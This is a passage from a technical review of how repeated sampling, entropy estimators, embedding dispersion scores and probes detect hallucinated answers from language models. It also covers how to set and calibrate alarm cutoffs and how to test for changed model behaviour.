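2. Calculate how much probability a sample of size n from this distribution would miss on average. A class with probability p contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ.
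3. Adjust m until the result of the second step equals m.
4. Use 1 − m as the coverage in the Chao–Shen formula.

For the counts 6, 2, 1 and 1 with one unseen class, m is about 0.13 and the entropy is 1.41 nats, almost the same as the Chao–Shen estimate of 1.42. The methods differ more when there are many classes. For ten samples from 20 to 50 equally likely classes, the average root-mean-square error was 1.39 nats for the plug-in estimate, 0.73 for Chao–Shen and 0.49 for SENECA. With ten or fewer classes, the errors were 0.33, 0.26 and 0.25, in the same order. SENECA also did best overall on 58 real collections of tropical insects. But if all the outputs agree, SENECA also gives an entropy of zero.

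Pan and colleagues also measured the error in each method's estimate of the number of classes, again using 100 samples as the reference. With five samples, the average error was 4.2 classes for a simple count, 3.5 for the hybrid and 2.9 for SHADE. With ten, the errors were 3.7, 3.1 and 3.0, so SHADE's advantage over the hybrid had almost disappeared.

All three papers also tested whether better estimates are better at identifying wrong answers, using the *AUROC*. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is chance. McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven methods by how often each had the higher AUROC in head-to-head comparisons. U_EigV ranked highest, although it doesn't estimate entropy. The hybrid class count and kernel language entropy, which also uses a network of outputs, came next. The hybrid entropy ranked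 fourth or fifth, and Chao–Shen, plain counting and both forms of semantic entropy all ranked between seventh and eleventh.

McCabe and Huang found even clearer evidence that accurate entropy estimates matter little here. On five models and six datasets, SENECA, Chao–Shen and three other corrected entropies all had higher average AUROCs than the standard forms of semantic entropy, but they differed from each other by less than 0.001. The gap between errors of 0.73 and 0.49 nats in the simulations had practically no effect on this task. The AUROC depends only on how prompts rank, and a correction that raises most estimates by similar amounts hardly changes the ranking.

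In tests by Pan and colleagues, SHADE had the highest mean AUROC with five samples, at 0.694 compared with 0.671 for plug-in entropy. With ten samples, SHADE stayed at 0.694 while plug-in entropy rose to 0.705. These differences deserve little weight. Discrete semantic entropy has the same formula as plug-in entropy, but the comparison lists it as a separate method with a mean of 0.649. The gap between these two is five times the ten-sample gap between SHADE and plug-in entropy, so implementation details seem to matter more than the choice of estimator.

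### Choosing how many samples to draw

Another option is to draw more samples only for the prompts that need them. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) does this with a Bayesian estimator, which starts with a belief about the class probabilities and updates it after each sample. The starting belief is a *Dirichlet distribution*, which in effect gives each of K possible classes α imaginary outputs before any real ones. The estimate is the average entropy under the updated belief, and the variance of the entropy shows how uncertain that estimate is.

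Unlike the other methods, this one gives a positive entropy when all the outputs agree. With two possible classes and α = 1, the estimate is 0.35 nats after five matching outputs, 0.25 after ten and 0.17 after twenty. These values depend on the initial belief, but the estimate falls because twenty matching outputs are stronger evidence of low entropy than five.

The number of possible classes, K, is normally unknown, so Ciosek and colleagues average over different values of K, weighted by how often each occurred among 200 training prompts from the same dataset. They also use the model's token probabilities to set a lower bound on the probability of each class, equal to the sum of the probabilities of the different texts already seen in it. Even one sample can therefore be informative. If the first output has a probability of 0.99, the entropy must be close to zero.

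The method keeps sampling until the variance of the entropy falls below a chosen limit. The published pseudocode has the inequality reversed. This rule can decide differently from the one Izzard and colleagues tested, which accepts a fact as soon as enough answers agree. In the example with two classes, the entropy has a standard deviation of 0.19 after five matching outputs but only 0.09 after a split of three to two. If the limit corresponds to a standard deviation between these values, the method stops after the split but continues after the agreement. The split leaves less uncertainty because entropy hardly changes when the probabilities are nearly even, while after five matching outputs the second class could still have a probability of 1% or 40%.

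Across three models and four datasets, Ciosek and colleagues' Bayesian estimator needed on average 59% as many samples as the standard method to reach the same AUROC. The advantage was greatest when there were very few samples. For Llama 2 on questions that people had typed into Google, with the number of samples fixed at two, the AUROC was 0.72 for the Bayesian estimator and 0.65 for the count-based entropy. With five samples, the values were 0.75 and 0.73. Part of this gain requires token probabilities, and the training prompts must resemble the prompts the monitor will check.

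### Errors in sorting outputs into classes

All these estimators assume that each output is in the right class. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where this assumption failed. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The exact date implies the year, but not the other way round, so the method put the answers in different classes and wrongly flagged them as a likely fabrication.

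McCabe and colleagues used a small entailment model to sort GPT-4o mini's answers to the POTATO questions, then compared the results with a person's labels. For questions with several classes of answer, the results matched the person's labels on 85% of pairs. When all the answers had the same meaning, they matched on 89%, and the entailment model wrongly separated the rest. One misplaced answer in a set of ten separates 9 of the 45 pairs, or 20%, so an 11% error rate is about what we would see if half of these sets had one misplaced answer.

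Corrections for unseen classes increase the error from putting an answer in the wrong class, because they treat a misplaced answer as a truly rare one. If ten answers have the same meaning but one is put in its own class, the true entropy is 0, the plug-in estimate is 0.33 and the Chao–Shen estimate is 0.53. Splitting classes by mistake can also offset the downward bias of the plug-in estimate, so correcting only the bias may leave the estimate too high.

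Looser rules cause the opposite error, grouping answers that contradict each other. For short answers about people's lives, Farquhar and colleagues count two answers as equivalent if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. This would put "1998" and "1 October 1998" together. But their procedure compares each new answer only with the first member of each class. If the first answer to a question about someone's birthplace is "France", then "Paris" and "Lyon" can both join its class. If "Paris" comes first, "Lyon" starts a new class, so the entropy depends on the order of the samples.

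Two 500-word answers almost never imply each other in full, so every long output would be its own class, and the plug-in entropy would be log n for every prompt. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims and generated six questions for each claim. They drew three new answers per question, added the original claim and averaged the entropies over the questions. With four answers, each question's entropy can't exceed log 4, or 1.39 nats, and averaging over questions doesn't remove the downward bias.

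They also needed a special rule for refusals. A model that always declines to answer gives only one kind of output, so its entropy would be zero, the same as if it had given one factual answer every time. They therefore set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

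## How well does dispersion across a few samples predict errors?

A rough dispersion score can still be useful if prompts that a model answers wrongly tend to score higher than those it answers correctly. Several teams have tested this with scores computed from embeddings. Their results range from no better than chance to nearly perfect, depending on the questions, the model and the encoder.

### Long answers

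The largest test comes from Bhardwaj and colleagues, who asked three models to write about 500 words on each of 1,182 topics, 1,000 from the quiz dataset TriviaQA and 182 from a collection of biographies. They collected about 65,000 responses, with up to 20 per quiz topic and 10 per biography from each model. GPT-4.1 Mini split each response into short statements and marked each one true or false by comparing it with a Wikipedia article. They defined a topic's factuality as the share of true statements, averaged over its responses.

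One test of the semantic isotropy score fitted a straight line to predict factuality from it. R² is the share of the variation in factuality between topics that the line explains. For Phi-3.5 Mini on the quiz topics, R² ranged from 0.27 to 0.43 across eight encoders. Even an R² of 0.43 leaves a lot of uncertainty about a single topic, because the typical prediction error is still √(1 − 0.43) ≈ 0.75 times the error from guessing the overall average every time.

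The full results cover 13 encoders, and the table gives the lowest and highest R² among them.

| Model that wrote the responses | Quiz topics | Biographies | Biographies, factuality measured with FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 to 0.27 | 0.43 to 0.50 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.12 to 0.43 | 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.51 to 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.00 to 0.14 | 0.31 to 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.61 |

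For GPT-4.1 Mini on the quiz topics, ten of the 13 encoders gave an R² below 0.03. Bhardwaj and colleagues doubt that the model's greater ability explains this, because the score worked well on its biographies. They suspect ambiguous topic names or something in the model's training. They also found that this model's isotropy scores were much closer together than the other two models' scores. This may be part of the explanation, because sampling error obscures small differences more easily than large ones.

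No encoder was reliably the best. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 was the worst of the 13 for Llama's quiz topics, with an R² of 0.002, but the third best for GPT-4.1 Mini's, with 0.13. On Llama's quiz topics, five of the 13 encoders did worse than *perplexity*, a simple measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own text, which had an R² of 0.09. Bhardwaj and colleagues' claim that their score beats existing methods "across the board" is therefore too strong. Someone without labelled data can't tell in advance whether they have picked one of those five encoders.

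The last two columns of the table use the same responses and embeddings and differ only in how they measure factuality. FactScore, an older method, breaks a biography into about 100 facts, while the newer method finds about 28 statements and marks vague ones as false. For Llama's biographies, changing the measure raised R² by more than any change of encoder did. A low R² can therefore result from noisy labels as well as from a weak score.

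Response length mattered less. Bhardwaj and colleagues cut Llama's 1,000-word responses to between 125 and 750 words and found similar results for most encoders, although OpenAI's text-embedding-3 did better on longer texts. They kept only the opening of each response, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model writes a short answer from the start.

### Short answers

Nguyen and colleagues tested their Radial Dispersion Score on short answers from four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The datasets were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), SciQ (easier science), simple arithmetic, and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). They drew ten samples per question and measured how well the score separated right from wrong *greedy* answers, which are the answers a model gives at temperature zero.

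The basic radial score had an average AUROC of 0.789 over the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and the version that weights outputs by probability had 0.797. The covariance trace of the same embeddings, the simplest dispersion score, averaged 0.776, only 0.013 below the basic radial score. With ten samples for every question, the trace is 0.9(1 − c), where c is the mean pairwise cosine, so the two are equivalent for ranking questions. The radial score did better than the trace in 14 of the 16 combinations, so its advantage is probably real on these datasets, but it is small compared with the differences between datasets. The radial score's AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.68 on GPQA and between 0.84 and 0.95 on SVAMP.

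For the two science datasets, an answer counted as correct if its word overlap with a reference answer was high enough. Phillips and colleagues warn that such labels can favour some uncertainty scores over others, especially if both the label and the score are sensitive to length. A long correct answer shares only a small proportion of its words with a short reference, so the rule may mark it wrong. If long answers also vary more across samples, a dispersion score will appear to have predicted an error when the answer was correct.

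Nguyen and colleagues also compared three encoders with 384, 768 and 1,024 dimensions, using Falcon3-7B. On GPQA, the larger encoders lowered the AUROC by 0.014 to 0.021. The researchers suggest this is because larger encoders use their dimensions less evenly, but differences this small could easily be due to chance on a dataset the size of GPQA.

### Do extra samples make detection worse?

The same team varied the number of samples from 5 to 40 for Falcon3-7B on two datasets. The table shows the AUROC for some of the scores.

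| Dataset and score | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA: covariance trace | 0.604 | 0.662 | 0.643 | 0.636 |
| GPQA: Radial Dispersion Score | 0.602 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.665 |
| GPQA: weighted version | 0.586 | 0.670 | 0.672 | 0.669 |
| SVAMP: covariance trace | 0.877 | 0.942 | 0.913 | 0.925 |
| SVAMP: Radial Dispersion Score | 0.866 | 0.947 | 0.913 | 0.934 |
| SVAMP: weighted version | 0.876 | 0.951 | 0.918 | 0.934 |
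| SVAMP: semantic entropy | 0.845 | 0.892 | 0.862 | 0.817 |

Many scores perform best with ten samples, including eight of the nine that Nguyen and colleagues tested on SVAMP. They suggest that additional samples have low probability and add noise. This explanation is hard to accept for the covariance trace. All the samples come from the same distribution, so the eleventh is no more likely to be improbable than the first. More samples also make the mean pairwise cosine more precise, and a more precise score should normally rank questions better.

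Chance is a more likely explanation. If A is the AUROC for w wrong and r right answers, a standard approximation for its squared standard error is

[A(1 − A) + (w − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (r − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (wr).

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so an AUROC of 0.67 has a standard error of 0.040 if the model answers 30% of them correctly, or 0.038 if it answers half correctly. Some of this error cancels when we compare two sample sizes on the same questions. If the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.8, their difference has a standard error of about 0.025. The trace's AUROC fell by 0.019 between ten and twenty samples, which is less than that standard error.

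The three embedding scores fall further on SVAMP, by 0.029 to 0.034. If the model gets 15% of 300 questions wrong, the same calculation gives a standard error of about 0.017 for the difference, so these falls are about two standard errors. But all three scores rise again at 40 samples, which they shouldn't do if extra samples were harmful. The eight scores also use the same outputs, so one lucky set of ten samples would lift them all together, which makes their shared peak closer to one independent observation than to eight.

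Semantic entropy may be an exception because it keeps falling, from 0.892 at ten samples to 0.817 at 40. The entailment model can mistakenly put an equivalent answer in a separate class each time an output is added, so its errors may add up, unlike errors in an average cosine.

Phillips and colleagues found that the AUROC of their Geometric Volume kept rising past ten samples. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, half of them answered wrongly, it was 0.705 with five samples, 0.731 with ten, 0.744 with fifteen and 0.752 with twenty. The standard deviation over three runs was at most 0.010. This experiment used far more questions than the GPQA one, so it is better evidence about the effect of extra samples.

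### Why detection levels off

Detection can improve very little after ten samples even though the estimate for each prompt is still rough. To see why, suppose that the true mean cosine averages 0.119 higher for prompts the model answers correctly than for those it answers wrongly, and is normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 in each group. The difference between a random prompt from the first group and one from the second then has a mean of 0.119 and a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2 = 0.141. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is 0.80.

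A sampling error with standard deviation s adds s² to the variance within each group. If Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, then

AUROC = Φ(0.119 / √(2(σ² + s²))).

The table uses the sampling errors from the earlier example of a model with two behaviours.

| Samples | Sampling error s | 95% range for one prompt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.095 | ±0.19 | 0.73 |
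| 10 | 0.064 | ±0.13 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.044 | ±0.09 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 0.031 | ±0.06 | 0.79 |
| no sampling error | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

With ten samples, the dispersion estimate for one prompt can easily be off by more than 0.119, the average difference between prompts with right answers and prompts with wrong answers. Yet the AUROC is only 0.04 below its limit. Most of the overlap between the two groups would remain without sampling error, because some prompts with right answers have high dispersion and some with wrong answers have low dispersion.

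The gain from ten to twenty samples is 0.02, smaller than the standard error of the difference on GPQA. Detecting it reliably would take well over 1,000 questions, so a flat curve on a small dataset is weak evidence that more samples don't help.

The results for Geometric Volume fit this pattern. If the error variance is proportional to 1/n, a formula of the same form reproduces all four AUROCs to within about 0.002 and implies a limit of about 0.78. Going from 20 to 40 samples would then add only about 0.01 to the AUROC. The extrapolation is rough, because Geometric Volume is not an average over pairs.

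Bhardwaj and colleagues' finding that six to eight samples are enough is also less conclusive than it seems, because it comes from the biographies, for which they had at most ten responses. It shows only that six to eight samples do about as well as ten. Sampling error multiplies R² by σ²/(σ² + s²). If σ and s were the same as in the example, an R² of 0.45 with ten samples would be about 0.40 with seven and 0.53 with twenty. The bootstrap standard deviations for the biographies were between 0.03 and 0.07, so a difference of 0.05 between seven and ten samples could easily go undetected. The experiment also can't rule out a further gain at twenty.

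### Comparisons with other methods

The embedding scores did much worse in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, a 2026 paper that tested versions of the Radial Dispersion Score and Semantic Volume on questions with audio, images or both. It used six samples per question. Both scores averaged an AUROC of 0.60 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and 0.58 and 0.59 for MiniCPM-o 4.5. The simplest alternative, *self-consistency*, is the share of samples that agree with the most common answer. It reached 0.59 for Gemini and 0.66 for MiniCPM. The paper mainly presents a rival method, but it tested all of these scores on the same answers.

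The averages combine types of question with very different results. On questions that combine audio and images, both dispersion scores were at chance for MiniCPM. On Gemini's audio questions, they reached 0.67. Self-consistency scored 0.45 on those questions, which means that answers with more agreement were slightly more likely to be wrong. Among audio questions with the same level of agreement, the dispersion scores still reached 0.75, so the embeddings contained information that a count of matching answers did not. These results may not carry over to text, because the questions include sound and images.

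Phillips and colleagues compared four methods of predicting errors in text, using four models and five sets of questions. Their Geometric Volume, computed from 20 texts per question, had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Semantic entropy was best in three, and Semantic Volume in none. P(true), the only one of the four that doesn't measure spread, was best in the other six. It is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct.

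In much larger samples, correct answers to a prompt cluster more tightly than fabricated ones, according to *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026). Its method, APORIA, uses 30 to 50 labelled responses to find the direction in the embedding space that best separates the two kinds, then labels the remaining responses automatically. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are really fabricated with the share of fabricated answers it finds, was above 90% for ten small models. The data were 150 responses from each model to each of 200 prompts, according to *APORIA*, a set of slides on the work (Onofri, 2026). The method sorts individual answers using many responses and some labels, so its score doesn't show how well the spread of ten unlabelled answers would predict errors.

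### Errors that a model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied mistakes that a model repeats every time, like the earlier answer about "AFC". They tested models from 2024 and, whenever a greedy answer was wrong, drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers had the same meaning.

Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors. The low values follow largely from the definition of a self-consistent error, which has zero entropy in the samples that define it. Its entropy can therefore equal that of a correct answer but never exceed it. AUROC counts a tie as half, so if 80% of correct answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4.

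Tan and colleagues compared nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but made self-consistent errors about as often or slightly more often, so self-consistent errors were a larger share of their mistakes.

The share of errors that are self-consistent limits the overall AUROC, which is an average over all wrong answers. Suppose the AUROC is 0.90 for inconsistent errors and 0.45 for self-consistent ones. If 20% of the errors are self-consistent, the overall value is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.81. If half of them are, it falls to about 0.68. Dispersion can therefore become worse at finding errors even as models make fewer of them. Drawing more samples doesn't help if the model would give the same wrong answer every time.

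Some self-consistent errors may still vary a little. By the earlier bound, the next answer after fifteen matching samples could differ with probability up to 18%. Some of these errors would probably become inconsistent at a temperature of 1 instead of 0.5.

Repeated errors also make it harder to correct an answer by choosing a better one from the samples. Phillips and colleagues drew 20 samples at a temperature of 1 and found that in about half of the cases where the greedy answer was wrong, all 20 samples were wrong too. Those wrong answers can differ from each other, so a dispersion score may still flag the prompt, but the samples contain no correct answer to choose.

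### Detectors that need one response

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Training requires responses labeled for correctness, but the finished probe needs only one response, so it avoids the sampling error that affects dispersion scores.

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, measure dispersion inside a single response. A model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer produces a vector. For every token, they apply two familiar formulas to these vectors instead of to samples: the log-determinant of the covariance and one minus the resultant length. They add the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities and train a small network on the whole sequence of these values.

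The probe's average AUROC was 0.80 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.69 for semantic entropy on both. The probe had an advantage in this comparison because semantic entropy uses no labels. The probe also failed on some tasks, such as the multiple-choice test MMLU, where its AUROC was 0.51 for the smaller model and 0.64 for the larger one.

Probes also work on long answers. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) found that probes matched the performance of methods that draw many samples, while using up to 100 times less computation. They tested open models with up to 405 billion parameters. Their probes could also assess another model's text by using the hidden states of a smaller open model that processes it, which helps with commercial models, since users usually can't access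 their hidden states.

Probes can also find some of the errors that a model repeats. Tan and colleagues' probes detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, and 0.69 to 0.79 when tested on questions from a different one. Both ranges are well above the results for semantic entropy, but below the same kind of probe's results on inconsistent errors.

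Adding a probe on a second model's hidden states raised the results for questions from the same dataset to between 0.81 and 0.93. Tan and colleagues tried this because different models rarely make the same mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They also compared four choices of second model for one model's answers, and a larger model from a different family worked best.

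## What can a monitor conclude from a dispersion reading?

A dispersion score can rank prompts better than chance without showing why a particular prompt scored high or low. Ten outputs may agree because the model knows the answer, or because software returned one stored answer ten times. Distinguishing these causes takes further checks, and it makes sense to start with the easiest.

### When the outputs agree

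Duplicated outputs are the easiest cause to rule out, because identical long answers are a clear sign of them. Short answers often match even when none was copied, so a monitor can ask for a few sentences of explanation and compare those instead.

A low temperature can also remove the scatter. A monitor can check for this by sampling a few control prompts that have many valid answers, such as a request for an animal that lives in the desert, under the same settings. If the answers used to vary and no longer do, the settings have probably changed, and a low reading on other prompts means little.

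Training can have the same effect at normal settings. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each of 790 questions from a benchmark of common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten fell into one class under a word-overlap rule. Grouping the answers by embeddings instead gave 79%, so the result depends heavily on the grouping rule. Instruction training seems to be a major cause. All answers agreed on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% for the instruction-trained version. Other model families had rates between 0.5% and 5.5%, so the same low reading is more informative for some models than for others. Semantic entropy does not help when all ten answers agree, but the entropy of the model's token probabilities still had an AUROC of 0.60 on those questions, so it is worth checking if the provider supplies them.

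No dispersion score can separate the two remaining possibilities, knowledge and a consistently repeated fault. Van Buuren asked a model 400 questions with and without their source passages. Among the questions it got right with the passage, the model repeated a right answer without it on 54 and a wrong one on 41, so 43% of these stable answers were wrong. A monitor can check for a repeated fault by supplying the source text and seeing whether the answer changes, as "Asian Football Confederation" did. Van Buuren's summary number, the share of the original entropy that the passage removes, misses this case because it is defined as zero when the original entropy is zero. The monitor therefore has to compare the answers themselves.

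If no source text exists, a monitor may still be able to check an answer against rules that any correct answer must satisfy. Izzard and colleagues, for example, checked that an ingredient marked alcohol-free had an alcohol content of zero. Their median error on nutrient amounts was 10.1% with rules and evidence from web searches, compared with 31.9% for a baseline without either. A second model can also help because, as Tan and colleagues found, different models rarely make the same mistake.

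### When the outputs differ

Varied wording is the most harmless cause of high dispersion. If the embeddings are scattered but the answers all mean the same thing, or if the scatter disappears when the prompt asks for only the bare answer, the model was only rephrasing.

When the outputs are a mixture of behaviours, the individual cosines form two clumps, one for pairs within a group and one for pairs across groups. A monitor can usually identify the behaviours, such as answering and refusing, by reading one output from each group. If the groups correspond to different call times, the provider may be sending requests to different versions of the model.

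Answers may also be spread out because the question has several right answers. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer. They scored 16 uncertainty measures by how much rejecting the most uncertain answers improved the average quality of the rest, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. All 16 measures scored lower on questions with several right answers than on questions with one, and semantic entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.43. A monitor can check for this case by verifying the differing answers one at a time. If several are correct, the spread is not a sign of a problem.

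Detecting a vague question requires a different check. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, ask a model to list ways of clarifying the question, group these by meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups. For "When did the series The Office end?", the clarifications would separate the American series from the British one. The method looks at clarifications because answers can vary even when the question has one meaning and agree when it has several. The tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. The method used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens than methods based on answers, but its average AUROC for detecting ambiguity was only 0.63, compared with 0.61, so it gives only a hint of ambiguity and will often be wrong.

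Even an imperfect measure of ambiguity may be useful when combined with uncertainty scores. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding such a measure improved error prediction for every model and dataset it tested, though its method needs training questions with ambiguity labels.

If none of these explanations fits, the model probably lacks the information, and supplying it should make the answers converge. In van Buuren's data, supplying the full passage removed about 80% of the entropy.

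### How many alarms are right

Most monitors raise an alarm when the reading passes a cutoff. How much to trust an alarm depends on both the score and how common bad cases are.

Suppose 1% of prompts get a bad answer and the score has an AUROC of 0.75, about what ten samples gave in the earlier model of detection. Assume also that the scores for good and bad answers are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Their means are then √2 × 0.674 = 0.95 standard deviations apart. A cutoff with a 5% false-alarm rate is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean for good answers and therefore 0.69 above the mean for bad ones, so it flags about 24% of bad answers.

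Out of 10,000 prompts, 100 are bad and 9,900 are good. The monitor catches 24 of the bad ones and raises 495 false alarms, so about 5% of its alarms are right. Prompts without an alarm are only slightly less likely to be bad than the average prompt (0.8% versus 1%).

| AUROC | False-alarm rate | Bad cases caught, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
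| 0.75 | 5% | 24 | 495 | 5% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 54 | 1,980 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 5% | 32 | 495 | 6% |
| 0.90 | 5% | 57 | 495 | 10% |

A stricter cutoff doesn't solve the problem. At an AUROC of 0.75, the cutoff would have to be so strict for half of the alarms to be right that it would catch only about one in 50,000 bad answers. The base rate of bad answers has a much larger effect. If 20% of prompts got bad answers, 55% of alarms would be right at the original cutoff.

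If an alarm only triggers more sampling, the cutoff can be looser, because a false alarm uses a few generations instead of a person's time. At a 20% false-alarm rate, the monitor flags 2,034 prompts, including 54 of the 100 bad ones. Drawing thirty more samples for each flagged prompt raises the total from 100,000 outputs to 161,000, compared with 400,000 if every prompt got forty samples.

The second reading should come from the new samples alone, because some prompts pass the first cutoff by luck. In the earlier model, good prompts that pass it look 0.17 more dispersed than the average good prompt, and about 0.05 of that is sampling error.

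More samples still measure only dispersion, however. In that model the AUROC could not exceed 0.80 even with no sampling error, and at 0.80 only 6% of alarms are right. Comparing answers with their source documents helps more. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) had GPT-4o mini do this, and it caught 67% of fabricated answers and wrongly flagged 7% of sound ones. If its mistakes were independent of the dispersion score, applying it to the 2,034 flagged prompts would leave 175 alarms, of which 36 (21%) would be right. Applying it to all 10,000 prompts would catch 67 bad cases, but only 9% of the alarms would be right, and it would take about five times as many calls as checking only the flagged prompts.

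### Setting the cutoff

A cutoff is valid only for the kind of prompt used to set it. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) set cutoffs for 19 uncertainty scores to catch a target share of wrong answers, then measured the share each caught on quiz questions. For the network score U_EigV and Llama 3 8B, the share caught differed from the target by an average of 4 percentage points when the cutoff also came from quiz questions and 19 points when it came from maths problems. For EigenScore, the difference rose from 4 points to 30. Semantic entropy was more stable, at 4 and 7 points. A monitor that handles several kinds of prompt therefore needs a calibration set for each.

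The number of samples also has to match the number used to set the cutoff. This applies even to the mean pairwise cosine, which doesn't drift with n, because fewer samples make readings noisier and push more good prompts past any fixed cutoff. In the earlier model, a cutoff that gives a 5% false-alarm rate with ten samples gives about 8% with five and 4% with twenty. If a call fails and only nine outputs arrive, requesting another is better than using the cutoff for ten.

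The encoder, temperature, length limit and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) should also be the same during calibration and in service. If the model or the encoder changes, the old cutoff's false-alarm rate is unknown until someone samples the calibration prompts again. Those prompts may also need new labels, since the updated model may answer different ones correctly.

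Checking many prompts at once requires a further correction. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of alarms that are false to a chosen level, such as 10%. For that level, it sorts the p-values of m prompts from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.1 × j/m, where j is its place in the order, and flags all prompts up to that point. With 10,000 prompts, a lone alarm would need a p-value of at most 0.00001, which requires ranking the prompt against at least 99,999 reference prompts. In the example with 1% bad cases, the procedure would almost never raise an alarm, because any cutoff that makes 90% of the alarms right misses almost every bad case.

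Using several scores on one prompt raises the same issue. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) converts each score into a p-value by ranking it among the scores for prompts that the model answers well. With four scores and a 10% false-alarm rate, its rule raises an alarm if the smallest p-value is at most 0.012, the second smallest at most 0.024, the third smallest at most 0.036 or the largest at most 0.048. A safety margin lowers each limit slightly. The limits hold however strongly the scores are correlated, which matters because all four may come from the same ten outputs.

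### What conformal calibration guarantees

*Conformal calibration* is based on ranking a new prompt among reference prompts, as in the earlier example with 99 of them. It assumes only that the new prompt is exchangeable with the reference prompts, and its guarantee depends on the choice of reference prompts.

*LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* uses prompts that the model answered correctly. If the chosen level is 90%, its theorem guarantees that the monitor accepts at least 90% of correctly answered prompts. The abstract claims a limit on the error rate among accepted answers, which doesn't follow from the theorem. Suppose the model answers 40% of prompts wrongly and the score is random. Accepting 90% of all prompts satisfies the theorem, but 40% of the accepted answers are wrong.

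The paper reports error rates below the chosen limits in its experiments, but its results don't fit its rule. Under that rule, tolerating more rejections of correct answers lowers the cutoff, so the monitor should accept fewer prompts. But the reported share of accepted prompts rises from 55% to 89% as the tolerance goes from 5% to 20%.

Sinha instead calibrated on fabricated answers, to guarantee catching 95% of them. On real fabrications by ChatGPT, the method caught 94.5%, close to the target, but also flagged every sound answer. On artificial fabrications, made by swapping answers between questions, it flagged no sound answers. The guarantee held about equally well in both cases because it covers only the share of fabrications caught, and a monitor can always catch 95% of them by flagging nearly everything. Sinha's scores compared each answer with its source documents and used no repeated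 samples, but the same limitation applies to dispersion scores.

The guarantee also holds only on average across prompts. If 90% of prompts are trivia and 10% are medical, a 5% false-alarm rate could mean 2% on trivia and 32% on medical prompts. The guarantee is also an average over possible reference sets, so the true rate for a particular set can differ from 5%. With 99 reference prompts and the fifth-lowest cosine as the cutoff, the true rate is between about 1.7% and 10% for 95% of such sets. With 999 prompts and the fiftieth-lowest cosine, the range is about 3.7% to 6.4%.

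### Detecting changed behaviour

Repeated sampling can also be used to check whether a model still behaves as it did last week, but comparing two dispersion readings is a poor way to do this. Suppose an update to the earlier model reverses the ratio of its two behaviours from 80:20 to 20:80. The true mean pairwise cosine stays at 0.772, although most answers are now of the other kind.

A *two-sample test* compares the outputs themselves. It needs a kernel, a function that scores how similar two outputs are. The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, is the average similarity between two old outputs, plus the average between two new ones, minus twice the average between an old output and a new one. (Some papers call the square root of this quantity the MMD.) With the cosine as the kernel, an old and a new output in the example have an average similarity of 0.32 × 0.9 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.628. The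 MMD is therefore 0.772 + 0.772 − 2 × 0.628 = 0.288. It would be 0 if nothing had changed.

With this kernel, the MMD equals the squared distance between the average old embedding and the average new one, so it misses changes that don't move the average. The *energy distance* avoids this by using straight-line distances. It is twice the average distance between an old and a new output, minus the average distance within the old set and the average distance within the new set, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

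Either statistic becomes much more useful when summed over many prompts. The p-value comes from a permutation test that shuffles the labels "old" and "new" separately within each prompt. If there are twenty prompts, each with five old and five new outputs, there are 252²⁰ possible labellings in total, so the smallest possible p-value is too small to limit the test.

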